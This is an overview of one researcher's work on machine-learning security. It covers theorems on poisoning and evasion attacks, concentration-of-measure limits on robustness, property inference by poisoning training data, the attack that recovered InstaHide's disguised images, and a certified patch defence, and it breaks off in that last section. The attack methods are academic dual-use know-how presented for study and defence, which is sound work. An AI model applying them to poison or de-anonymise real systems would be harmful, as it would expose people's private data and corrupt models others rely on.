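# Saeed Mahloujifar: a research career from cryptographic theory to machine-learning security at Meta

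## Education, career outline and first work on tampering attacks (2015–2018)

Saeed Mahloujifar is a computer scientist who works on the security and privacy of machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by people. He received his doctorate from the University of Virginia in 2020 and later became a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. Much of his work consists of theorems about what an attacker with specified powers can do to any learning system and what a defender can guarantee.

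Four terms recur in that work. In an evasion attack, an attacker slightly changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes part of the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given record, such as a patient's file, was in its training data. Differential privacy limits such leaks by guaranteeing that adding or removing one person's record changes the distribution of an algorithm's output only by a bounded amount.

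### Career

The degrees and posts below come from Mahloujifar's personal web page. The collaborators are frequent or early co-authors listed in *Saeed Mahloujifar*, an entry in the dblp computer-science bibliography.

| Date | Degree or post | Main collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | BSc in computer engineering, Sharif University of Technology | Aria Rezaei, Mahdieh Soleymani |
| 2020 | PhD in computer science, University of Virginia | Mohammad Mahmoody (adviser), Dimitrios Diochnos, David Evans, Omid Etesami, Sanjam Garg, Somesh Jha |
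| Summers of 2019 and 2020 | Research intern, Microsoft Research, Redmond | Melissa Chase, Esha Ghosh |
| After the PhD | Postdoctoral researcher, Princeton University | Prateek Mittal, Chong Xiang, Vikash Sehwag, Xinyu Tang |
| After Princeton | Research scientist, FAIR (Meta) | Kamalika Chaudhuri and Chuan Guo (joint papers from 2024), Narine Kokhlikyan (from 2025) |

His first publications were about community detection, the task of finding groups of closely linked members in a network, and did not involve attackers. A bibliography page under the name *Saeed Mahlouji Far*, the spelling he also uses in his mailing address, lists two papers from 2015. One, with Rezaei and Soleymani, presents a nearly linear-time method for networks whose groups are hard to make out. The other is about label propagation, a community detection technique in which each member of the network repeatedly adopts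 the most common label among its neighbors.

Mahloujifar changed subjects at Virginia, under Mahmoody, who had already studied what happens to cryptography when someone tampers with its random numbers. Mahmoody co-authored nearly everything Mahloujifar published as a doctoral student, and the two were still writing together in 2024.

### From coin tossing to training data

A coin-tossing protocol lets two or more people who distrust each other toss a coin from a distance. Each person makes some random choices, they exchange messages that depend on those choices, and a fixed rule turns the messages into one shared bit, heads or tails. An attacker who controls some of the messages will try to bias the bit, for example by making heads come up more than half the time. Theorists study how much bias an attacker can cause with a given amount of control, whatever the rule.

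Nearly the same problem arises when training examples replace the messages. A learning algorithm receives a sequence of random examples and produces a model. For a fixed test input that the attacker cares about, let f be a function of the training sequence that equals 1 if the resulting model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average of f is then the probability that the model fails on that input, so a method for raising the average of any such function is also a method for poisoning any learning algorithm.

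In their first joint paper, *Blockwise p-Tampering Attacks on Cryptographic Primitives, Extractors, and Learners* (2017), Mahloujifar and Mahmoody noted that p-tampering resembles attacks on coin tossing, with one difference. A dishonest party in coin tossing controls only its own turns, whereas a p-tampering attacker gains control of each block of random data independently with probability p. Mahloujifar's 2020 Virginia dissertation, *A Formal Approach to Adversarial Machine Learning*, traced most of its attacks to coin-tossing attacks in cryptography.

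The tampering model came from *On the Impossibility of Cryptography with Tamperable Randomness* (Austrin, Chung and colleagues, 2013), which Mahmoody co-wrote. In this model, a virus inside a device can read everything but can change each random bit only as it arrives, and only with probability p. Such a virus can break any secure encryption scheme, any bit commitment (a digital sealed envelope) and any zero-knowledge protocol (a proof that reveals nothing except that a claim is true). The attacks rely on a general result about functions of random bits. If a function's output stays within fixed limits and can be computed efficiently, the virus can raise the average output by an amount proportional to p times the output's variance.

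An attacker may need little control to bias a result. If 101 fair coins are tossed and the majority wins, heads wins with probability 0.5. Now suppose each coin has a 0.1 probability of coming under the attacker's control, and the attacker turns every such coin to heads. Each coin then shows heads with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The expected number of heads rises from 50.5 to about 55.6, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the 51 heads needed to win are about one standard deviation below the average. Heads now wins with probability of about 0.84, though the attacker controls only about ten coins.

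Majority is easy to attack because every coin affects the result in the same way, so the attacker always knows which value to choose. With a learning algorithm, the choice is not obvious, because whether a given example pushes the model toward a mistake depends on all the others, including those that have not arrived yet.

### The blockwise attack

The attacker in the 2017 paper knows the learning algorithm, has a target input from the start, remembers every earlier block, and can draw honest samples from the same source as the training data. But the attacker must decide on each block before the next one is generated, cannot choose which blocks are open to tampering, and can insert only data that the honest source could have produced.

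Because of this last rule, the poisoned examples keep correct labels. If the source yields only correctly labeled examples, so does the attacker, who would label a picture of a cat "cat". The attacker does harm by choosing which examples to supply. They can repeat one example, which leaves the learner with less to learn from, or pick correctly labeled examples that happen to mislead this particular algorithm. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody called such attacks "defensible", since nobody could prove in court that the data did not come from honest sampling.

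This differs from the malicious noise model that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1980s, in which the adversary also gets random chances to tamper but may insert wrong labels. The best-known impossibility proofs in that model needed wrong labels and let the theorist choose a difficult data distribution. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody took the distribution as given and used it to attack the learner.

Could they not simply have treated each block as a string of bits and reused the earlier attack? They considered this and found three faults with it. The achievable bias shrinks as blocks grow longer. The trick works only for uniformly random bits, which training examples are not. And the attacker would need to know the exact tampering probability. The earlier attack also worked by flipping bits, and there is no such thing as flipping a photograph. So they designed a new one, "one rejection sampling".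 When a block falls open, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw a candidate block from the honest source, then draw imaginary versions of all the blocks still to come.
2. Evaluate f on the completed sequence. For a learner, this means training a model on it and checking how badly that model does on the target.
3. Toss a coin weighted by the score, so that a high score makes it likely that the candidate stays. If the coin goes against the candidate, draw one fresh block and use it, whatever it is.

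The variance enters through step 3. Each block moves the expected value of f up or down a little. On average, the attack gains p/2 times the square of that movement at each block, and over an untouched sequence the squared movements add up to exactly the variance of f. (A constant function has no variance and cannot be biased.) The hard part of the proof is accounting for the attack's own changes to the sequence. After the first change, later blocks follow a history that the honest source might rarely have produced, so the proof has to show that at every point either the average has already risen or enough variance remains to exploit.

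For functions with values between −1 and +1, the published theorem guarantees a rise of at least p/(3+4p) times the variance. For values between 0 and 1, the factor becomes 2p/(3+4p). The first figure was too high, and the full version of the blockwise paper lowered it to p/(3+5p), according to a footnote in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017).

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a classifier is right or wrong, a separate greedy attack does better. If a deterministic learner fails on the target with probability δ, the attack raises this to at least δ/(1 − p(1 − δ)), minus an error term that the attacker can make arbitrarily small with more computing time. With p = 0.1, a failure rate of 5% is guaranteed to rise only to about 5.5%. To double a small failure rate, the attacker needs p of roughly one half. Both 2017 papers describe driving the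 error close to one, but the formula guarantees this only when p is also close to one.

By the same formula, if a yes-or-no function comes out "yes" half the time, an attacker with p = 0.1 can raise the probability of "yes" to at least 0.526. In the coin example, the attacker raised it to 0.84 for majority, so the guarantee can be far below what an attacker achieves in a particular case. But no general guarantee can be much better, because the blockwise paper also shows that for some functions with average μ, even an attacker with unlimited computing power gains at most ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ) times p times the variance. At μ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, such an attacker can reach at most 0.535.

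The cryptographic results for bits also hold for blocks. The attack breaks encryption, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with an advantage proportional to p, regardless of how the device groups its randomness into blocks. It still works if the tampering probability varies, as long as that probability never drops below p.

### The sequel with Diochnos

The blockwise paper's best bound held for yes-or-no outcomes. For graded outcomes, such as the size of an error or the average loss of a learner that makes random choices, an attacker could reach the same bound only with exponential computing time. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, written with Dimitrios Diochnos, also at Virginia, reduced this to polynomial time, according to the abstract of its 2018 conference version. The improvement applied to graded outcomes and did not change the result for plain classification errors. For any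 function with values from 0 to 1, average μ and variance ν, the new attack raises the average by at least pν/(1 + pμ − p), again up to a small error. At p = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, this is about 3.7 times the corrected guarantee of the earlier efficient attack.

The new attack can reject more than once. At each open block, the attacker calculates the expected outcome before the block is chosen, a, and the expected outcome if the candidate goes in, b. They reject the candidate with probability (1 − b)/(2 − p − (1 − p)a), draw another, and repeat until one is accepted. (The original formula uses a scale from −1 to +1; this version uses 0 to 1.) This multiplies the probability of every possible training sequence z by (1 − p + p·f(z))/(1 − p + pμ). With p = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, sequences that make the model fail become about 5% more likely and those that make it succeed about 5% less likely, which raises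 the expected outcome from 0.5 to 0.526.

The attacker cannot compute a and b exactly, so it estimates them by sampling many random continuations, and it stops the loop after a set number of rejections. The attack runs in polynomial time but can still require a lot of computation. With the method Mahloujifar and colleagues give, estimating one such number to within 0.01 takes about 530,000 continuations, and for a learner each continuation is a full training run. One-rejection sampling has a weaker guarantee but needs only one training run per open block. Neither paper includes experiments, and the results are best read as statements about what no learning algorithm can rule out.

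Mahloujifar and his coauthors also studied a weaker "p-resetting" attacker, who can only keep an example or replace it once with a fresh draw. This attacker still gains pν/(1 + pμ), nearly as much as the stronger attacker when p is small, and can poison a training set of n examples using a pool of about (1 + p)n correctly labeled ones.

The attacks above aim at one chosen target. The other half of the sequel is about whether an attacker can ruin a model in general, on random test inputs. The setting is Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, find a model with low error once it has enough examples. If some available model fits the data perfectly, and any model that fits enough honest examples is a good one, then p-tampering cannot prevent learning for any constant p below 1. A fraction of about 1 − p of the examples is still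 honest and random, and the inserted ones also have correct labels, so a model that fits the whole set also fits the honest part. The learner just needs more data. If wrong labels were allowed, an adversary who controlled about half the examples in a two-class problem could make the labels pure noise.

An attacker can make learning fail even if every training example is correctly labeled. Mahloujifar and colleagues let the attacker choose up to pn of the n training examples to replace with other correctly labeled ones. Learning still succeeds if the attacker must decide whether to replace each example before seeing it, but can fail if the attacker sees it first. Failure is possible with only about 2/p inputs, all equally likely. Each input then makes up roughly a fraction p/2 of the training data, so the attacker can replace every appearance of one input with other correctly labeled examples.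 The learner cannot determine the missing input's label, however much data it collects.

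## Limits on robust learning: the Virginia doctorate and its sequels

A p-tampering attacker gets random chances to interfere, and the guaranteed damage is small. For the rest of the doctorate, Mahloujifar worked mainly on attackers who choose where to interfere, which lets them do far more harm with the same number of changes. In the July 2020 dissertation, Mahloujifar collected evasion and poisoning attacks that apply to any learning algorithm and any classification model, as long as the data meet certain conditions and the model already makes some mistakes. The dissertation also addresses whether hard computational problems, on which modern cryptography relies, could stop such attacks.

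### Three definitions of a successful attack

Whether every classifier is vulnerable depends on what counts as a successful evasion attack. Let h be the model and c the ground truth, a function that gives the correct label of every input. The attacker changes an input x into a nearby input x′. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found three tests of success in the literature.

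| Definition | The attack succeeds if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The model gets the changed input wrong |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The model changes its answer |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The model's answer differs from the correct label of the original input |

Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has some x′ within the allowed distance for which the attack succeeds.

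For photographs, the three definitions usually give the same result. A change too small for a person to notice doesn't change the correct label, so if the model was right about x, any change of answer is a mistake. The definitions give different results when a small change alters the correct label. A perfect model then correctly changes its answer, but the second and third definitions count this as a successful attack. Under the error-region definition, a perfect model has no adversarial risk.

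The definitions can also give very different measures of robustness for imperfect models. Diochnos and colleagues compared them on rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1, with inputs made of random bits. Suppose the correct list has 5 bits and the model has learned a list of 50. An attacker must flip about 25 bits on average to change the model's answer, since about half of the 50 are usually 0, but needs at most 6 flips on average to make the model wrong. The prediction-change definition therefore makes the model look at least four times as robust as it is. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, often produces lists that are too long in this way. Diochnos and colleagues recommended the error-region definition for general use, and the results below rely on it.

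### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small, a property called concentration of measure. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) applied it to the error region, the set of inputs that a model gets wrong. If the space is concentrated and the model errs on 1% of inputs, nearly every input is close to one of those errors, whatever the model's other properties.

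The proof has two steps. Concentration is usually stated for sets that hold at least half of the probability. Suppose that for every such set, all but a fraction α of points lie within distance b of it, and that the model's error rate is greater than α. Let S be the set of inputs more than b away from any error. If S held at least half of the probability, the points within b of S would make up at least 1 − α of the space, so they would have to include an error, which contradicts the definition of S. S therefore holds less than half, and an attacker who can move an input by b can reach an error from more than half of all inputs. Concentration then applies to this larger set, so with some further distance the attacker can reach an error from almost all inputs.

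Other researchers had already proved results of this kind for points on a sphere and for Gaussian data, and Diochnos and colleagues had done so for random bits. The general theorem has looser constants, but it covers all three cases and many other spaces. These include any product space, in which the coordinates of an input are independent of each other, with distance measured as the number of coordinates changed (the Hamming distance).

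Take a product space with n coordinates and a model whose errors have probability e. To reach an error from all but a fraction d of inputs, it is enough to change about

√(n/2) × (√ln(1/e) + √ln(1/d))

coordinates. To see why, let D be the number of coordinates an attacker must change to turn a given input into an error. Changing one coordinate alters D by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a function strays from its average: it falls b or more below with probability at most exp(−2b²/n), and the same limit holds above. Now D is 0 on the errors themselves, which have probability e. If the average of D is a, then e can be at most exp(−2a²/n), so a is at most √(n/2) × √ln(1/e). That is the first term. The second is the extra allowance needed to cover all but a fraction d of the inputs whose D is above average.

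With n = 10,000 and e = d = 0.01, each term is about 152 and the total is about 304 changes, or 3% of the coordinates. Making the model much more accurate would not make it much safer, since an error rate of one in a million would raise the total only to about 415. The number of coordinates matters more, because the total grows with √n. With 100 coordinates the attacker may have to change 30 of them, which is a large share, but with a million coordinates about 3,000 changes are enough, or 0.3%. The general bound is not far off for the special case of random bits, where mathematicians know exactly which sets expand most slowly and Diochnos and colleagues had calculated about 234 changes for n = 10,000.

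### The same bound for training data

A training set of 10,000 independent examples is also a point in a product space, with one labeled example in each coordinate. Here "bad" training sets, those from which the learner produces a model that gets some chosen input wrong, take the place of the model's errors. If 1% of training sets are bad, at least 99% can be made bad by replacing at most 304 examples. An attacker who makes these replacements raises the probability of failure on the chosen input from 1% to 99%. The replacement examples are correctly labeled, because all examples in the space are.

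A p-tampering attacker with p = 0.03 can change about as many examples, but the greedy attack is only guaranteed to raise a 1% probability to about 1.03%. The new attacker does much better because it chooses which examples to replace.

This attacker also knows more, since the theorem assumes someone who knows the target input and sees the whole training set before changing anything. It also assumes that the attacker has unlimited computing power, that the examples are independent and that the learner is deterministic, so that the training set fixes the model. The attack also needs some initial chance of failure to amplify. If that probability shrinks exponentially as the number of examples m grows, then ln(1/e) grows in proportion to m, and so does the number of replacements. But Mahloujifar and colleagues pointed out that the usual learning guarantees only make the error polynomially small,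 in which case roughly √m replacements suffice, up to a logarithmic factor. The attacker can also aim at other bad events, such as a model whose overall error exceeds some threshold.

Hospitals or companies may also train a model jointly, each supplying its own data. An attacker who controls some of these parties controls their examples in groups, whereas ordinary p-tampering assumes that each example becomes open to tampering independently. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) generalizes p-tampering to remove this assumption. If the attacker controls k of m parties and can tamper with a fraction p of each one's data, the attack amounts to tampering with probability p × k/m. For an attacker who controls three of ten parties and can tamper with half of each one's data, this probability is 0.15.

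### Does limited computing power protect the learner?

These theorems show that a damaging change exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Cryptography relies on a similar computational difficulty. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break any method that hides a long message with a short key, but people still rely on these methods because real attackers cannot do the computation. Perhaps classifiers could be safe in the same way.

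For product spaces the answer is no. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an attack that runs in polynomial time and, for a model with a constant error rate, changes only on the order of √n coordinates. They adapted it from a recent attack on coin tossing. The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and at each one estimates, by sampling random completions, the probability that the finished input will be an error. Then:

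1. If some value for the current coordinate would raise this probability by at least λ, a threshold of about 1/√n, the attacker puts that value in.
2. If the existing value would lower the probability by λ or more, the attacker replaces it with the best available value.
3. Otherwise the attacker leaves the coordinate alone.

The untouched coordinates move the probability up and down in small steps that mostly cancel out, while the attacker's changes push it upward, so it very likely ends at 1. The attacker must be able to query the model, look up correct labels and sample inputs, but does not need to know how the model works. The same procedure poisons training data one example at a time, without seeing later examples. The attacker in the earlier poisoning theorem therefore does not need to have unlimited computing power or see the training set in advance.

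This attack breaks down when the initial error rate is below about 1/√n, because the number of changes it needs approaches n. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this restriction by measuring changes in the probability of reaching an error as ratios instead of differences. If that probability is 0.001 and the threshold λ is 0.01, the original attacker would not act to prevent a drop to zero, because the drop is smaller than λ, and the attack would fail. The new attacker acts whenever changing a coordinate would multiply the probability by a certain factor, or leaving the coordinate alone would divide it by that factor, so the probability never reaches zero.

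The resulting number of changes is optimal up to a constant factor. If the attacker knew all the probabilities exactly, the attack would always end in an error and would make at most √(2n × ln(1/e)) changes on average. For n = 10,000 and e = 0.01, this bound is again about 304, twice the average of 152 from the existence argument. The attacker would act on relative gains of about 3%. A real attacker must estimate the probabilities, and gives up in the rare runs where they become too small to estimate.

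Etesami and colleagues showed that simpler searches, in which the attacker tests only inputs close to the original or fixes every query in advance, can need exponentially many queries. To find a nearby error efficiently, the attacker has to query distant inputs as well. A sequel, *Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions* (Etesami, Gao and colleagues, 2021), covers attackers who can make far fewer than √n changes. With k changes, such an attacker can raise the probability of an outcome from μ by an amount proportional to μk/√n, and the result carries over to poisoning.

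Outside product spaces, computational hardness can help models resist attacks. Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved this in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) by constructing classification tasks. They start with any task and a model that is usually right but easy to attack. They attach to each input a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the public key that anyone can use to check it. The new model checks the signature first and refuses to answer if it is invalid. Otherwise, it answers as the old model would.

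An attacker who alters the input now needs a new signature, and forging one is computationally infeasible. The attacker might instead substitute their own public key and sign the altered input with the matching secret key. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it takes more changes than the attacker can make. An attacker with unlimited computing power could still find a valid signature by trying every possibility, and would succeed as often as they would against the old model.

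A model cannot always refuse to answer, for instance when a car has to react to a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues therefore built a second task with two labels, where the model must always choose one. Attackers with limited computing power almost never succeed, while unlimited ones succeed about half the time. Conversely, the researchers proved that if the inputs are easy to sample, such a gap between limited and unlimited attackers can exist only if some problems in NP (those whose solutions are easy to check) are hard even on average.

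The two sets of results are compatible because the fast evasion attacks assume independent coordinates. In the signed task, the signature depends on the rest of the input, so an attacker who changes only some coordinates produces an invalid input. But signatures would not stop the poisoning attacks, because each coordinate there is a complete example, independent of the others, and the attacker can draw correctly signed replacements from the honest source.

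Photographs fit neither case, because their pixels depend on each other and the task has no built-in signatures. Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness can protect image classifiers.

### Are real images concentrated?

The main objection to all the evasion results is that they may not apply to the data people care about. Nobody has an exact description of the distribution of natural images, and it may not be concentrated enough for the theorems to limit robustness much. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody tested this with two Virginia colleagues, Xiao Zhang and David Evans, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They looked for a region that holds at least a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when expanded to include every image within the attacker's reach. If even the best such region expands to cover nearly everything, no model that misclassifies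 that share of images can be robust, but if some region barely grows, concentration does not rule out a robust model.

Mahloujifar and colleagues could not search all possible regions, so they searched simple shapes. For attacks that may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, each candidate error region is everything outside a set of boxes. A program ranks the training images by how close their neighbors are, sorts the most tightly packed ones into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It adjusts how many images to box in to find the region that grows least while still holding the required share. The researchers proved that the best region of this form gives the true concentration in the limit, as the number of boxes and the number of sample images grow together.

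They ran the search on several benchmarks, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). The table compares the regions they found with a well-known classifier that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Region found: share of images before and after growing | Madry classifier: error rate without and with attack |
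|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

On MNIST, the classifier was close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 53% of images, but concentration could explain success on only about 29%. The true limit may be lower, since the search covered only some of the possible regions. The gap was also wide on MNIST when attacks were constrained by the total (Euclidean) size of the change: the best region grew from 1.08% to 2.12%, while a leading robust classifier had an error rate of 20% under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason image classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility results, including their own, are no reason to give up on better classifiers.

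That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't mean that a better classifier is achievable, because there may be no practical way to train a model whose mistakes fall exactly in that region. The estimates are also rough. In one CIFAR-10 run, the expanded region covered 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the test images, and adding more boxes made such overfitting worse.

Evans's group continued this work after Mahloujifar had left for Princeton. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half spaces, regions that lie entirely on one side of a flat boundary. The University of Virginia described the results as an improvement on the 2019 estimates and a further reason to pursue stronger defenses. The original search could still select a region that no real classifier would get wrong. A second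 follow-up, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), addressed this by restricting the search to regions where the correct labels are sufficiently uncertain, since labels tend to be uncertain where classifiers make mistakes. This restriction can only raise the estimate of the lowest achievable adversarial risk.

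## Microsoft Research and Princeton: privacy attacks and certified defenses

After proving general theorems during his years in Virginia, Mahloujifar turned to more specific targets and ran more experiments, and privacy became as important in his work as security. He interned at Microsoft Research in the summers of 2019 and 2020, then joined Prateek Mittal's group at Princeton.

### Poisoning data to learn about it

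Suppose several small companies pool their emails to train a spam filter. They are happy to share the filter, but none wants the others to know how many of its emails are negative in tone, since a rise near the end of a quarter could point to poor results. Property inference means working out an overall fact like this about the training data from the trained model, while membership inference means working out whether a single record was in the data. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) asked whether one contributor could learn more from the model about the others' data by submitting poisoned data. Earlier poisoning attacks had aimed to make models less accurate.

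The paper probably grew out of the internships, since it appeared in January 2021, a few months after the second one, and both coauthors worked at Microsoft Research. But it does not mention an internship and lists Mahloujifar's affiliation as Princeton. A second paper with Chase, Ghosh and others followed in June 2021, according to dblp. It covers membership inference against word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words).

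The attacker in the property inference paper never sees the other companies' emails. They know the training method, can obtain typical emails with and without the property, and can check whether the finished filter marks an email as spam. They want to know which of two possible shares is correct, for example whether 30% or 70% of the emails are negative. To find out, they submit negative emails, all labeled as spam.

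Suppose the training set has 1,000 emails, and the attacker supplies 100 of them, all negative and labeled spam. Suppose also that 37% of the honest negative emails are spam, and that nothing else about them helps to tell which. If 30% of the 900 honest emails are negative, that makes 270, about 100 of them spam. With the attacker's emails added, 200 of 370 negative emails are labeled spam, or 54%, so an accurate filter will call a negative email spam. If 70% are negative, that makes 630, about 233 of them spam. With the attacker's emails added, only 333 of 730 are labeled spam, or 46%, so the filter will let a negative email through. The attacker can therefore use the filter's answer to tell which of the two percentages is correct.

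With these numbers, the trick works only on ambiguous negative emails, those whose probability of being spam is between about 32% and 42%. Chase and colleagues proved that the attack succeeds if there are enough such inputs and the learning algorithm gets close to the best possible accuracy on both honest and poisoned data. If training fails to reach that accuracy with probability δ, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at least 1 − 2δ, so a better learning algorithm is easier to attack. Unlike the Virginia poisoning attacks, this one doesn't require a deterministic learner or an initial chance of failure.

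Differential privacy does not guarantee protection here, because the share of negative emails is a property of the whole dataset rather than of any one record.

In practice the attacker does not know exactly how ambiguous each input is, so Chase and colleagues had the attacker train a group of models and choose inputs on which the models disagreed. The attacker then ran the attack on simulated datasets with each of the two shares, and trained a simple linear model to infer the true share from the answers. The table shows how often the attacker guessed correctly about US census data, where the model's task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

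| Shares to tell apart | Earlier attack that reads the model's weights, no poisoning | New attack, no poisoning | New attack, 3–5% poisoned | New attack, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or 60% women | 96% | 61% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% or 25% Black people | 95% | 55% | 97% | 98% |
| 5% or 15% with a random marker | 52% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The random marker was a bit that the researchers added to each record, unrelated to income or anything else. It doesn't help a model make predictions, so without poisoning neither attack could learn anything about it. Poisoning created a link between the marker and the label, which made it possible to infer the share from the model. The new attack was also faster, taking 161 seconds to infer the share of women, compared with 1,533 for the earlier one.

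The method also worked on a spam filter trained on emails from the energy company Enron. With about 10% of the training data poisoned, the attacker could tell about nine times out of ten whether 5% or 10% of the emails were negative. More poison made the attack less accurate, probably because it displaced the honest data that the attacker wanted to learn about.

Larger neural networks leaked less when training data were scarce. With 1,000 training records, the attack's accuracy fell from 100% against a network with one hidden layer to 81% against one with five. It rose to 92% when the researchers used 10,000 records and more simulated models. The attack does best against models that generalize well, although people usually associate privacy leaks with models that memorize their data.

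The experiments mostly used training sets of only 1,000 or 2,000 records, and the attacker knew the two candidate shares in advance. Someone who inspected the training data might also notice the poison. *SNAP* (2022) later presented a new attack that had a 34% higher success rate on the census data and ran 56.5 times faster, and extended it to estimate the exact share. According to lecture slides from Northeastern University, the new attack also needs four to six times less poisoning.

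### InstaHide and the limits of disguised data

Hospitals might want to train a model on their patients' scans without showing the scans to whoever does the training. Cryptographic methods make this possible but are slow, and differential privacy, which protects against leaks from the finished model, usually reduces accuracy. InstaHide, which Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora published in 2020, was designed to protect privacy with little loss of speed or accuracy. The owner disguises each image and hands over only the disguised versions, which an ordinary learning algorithm then trains on.

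InstaHide first rescales an image's pixel values to lie between −1 and 1. It then blends the image with another private image and a few public ones in random proportions, and randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. The result looks like noise to a person, but Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) that training on such images reduces accuracy by less than 6% on standard benchmarks. InstaHide's designers argued that an attacker would have to search through an enormous number of combinations of public images.

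In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), a group of nine that included Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, found a way that takes much less computation. Random sign flips hide only the sign of each pixel, so the attacker can work with absolute values. Training also disguises every image anew in each pass over the data, so the attacker sees each private image in many different blends. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize when two disguised images share a private image, grouped the disguised images that did, and solved for the image that each group had in common.

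InstaHide's designers had published a challenge with 5,000 disguised versions of 100 private images. The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. Blending in more images, which was supposed to make InstaHide safer, helped the attacker because the extra images averaged out into even noise. Another version of the attack needed only one disguised copy of each image, but it required knowledge of the public images and sometimes failed.

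Carlini and colleagues also proved limits on what any such encoding can hide. Suppose an encoding is good enough for learning some rule that sorts images into two classes, and also for learning the same rule with the labels swapped. Someone who receives the encoded data can easily tell which version it came from by training a model and seeing which rule it learned. One encoded dataset can be turned into the other by replacing one example at a time. Each replacement may be hard to detect, but together they make an obvious difference, so at least one must be detectable to some degree.

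In the proof, each replacement swaps one example for another with the same label, and the datasets before and after the swap follow the same labeling rule. For a dataset of n examples, the attacker's guess about which dataset was encoded then beats a coin toss by about 1/(3n), or a third of a percentage point for 100 images. Cryptographers would reject an encryption scheme with a leak of this size, but differential privacy can allow it, so the theorem does not imply that an attacker can reconstruct images.

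A second theorem shows a much larger leak for schemes like InstaHide, which encode images separately from their labels. Suppose models trained on encoded images can answer 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions about an image from its encoding, each with 75% accuracy. An attacker who wants to know whether an encoding came from a particular image can compare these answers with the true answers for that image. On average, about 750 will match if the encoding came from that image, and about 500 if it came from an unrelated one. The argument applies only to encodings that are useful for many tasks. An encoding for a single task could replace each image with its label and hide everything else, though whoever made it would already have to know the labels.

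Bell Labs awarded InstaHide second place in its 2020 prize about a month after the attack came out. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, complained that the designers had never defined the privacy they promised, so nobody could prove them wrong. Carlini also quoted Arora's reply to the attack, which said that InstaHide was "never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA" and that the attack was not yet cost-effective. Carlini estimated that the attack cost under $20 in rented computing time. The designers told Carlini that the prize committee had known about the attack.

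Huang and colleagues, who included all four of InstaHide's designers, later pointed out that nobody had tested the attack in federated learning, where participants keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. An eavesdropper would see only updates computed from the disguised images. This does limit what Carlini and colleagues showed, but privacy would then depend on keeping the disguised images secret, and the designers had released such images in their own challenge.

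*A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reported that randomly altering the images before blending them defeated the original attack, but presented a new attack that still recovered them. Six of the nine researchers behind the original InstaHide attack also broke another encoding scheme, NeuraCrypt. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved that scheme's public challenge perfectly by building up a 1% advantage over guessing, step by step, into a complete break.

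### PatchCleanser

At Princeton, Mahloujifar also worked on certified defenses, which come with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's prediction on a given input. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a certified defense against adversarial patches, which an attacker can print and stick on an object to gain full control over one region of a camera's image.

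Earlier certified defenses mostly used networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small area of the image, so that a patch could corrupt only a few features. This restriction also made the networks less accurate. The best of them got about 55% of clean images right on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, while undefended classifiers reached 80–90%. PatchCleanser changes only the image, so it works with any classifier.

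The defender covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks. Nobody knows where the patch is, so the set of masks must be large enough that at least one of them hides the patch completely, wherever it is. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the area), 36 overlapping masks in a six-by-six grid are enough if each is 64 pixels wide. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

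1. Apply each mask in turn and record the classifier's answers. If they all agree, return that answer.
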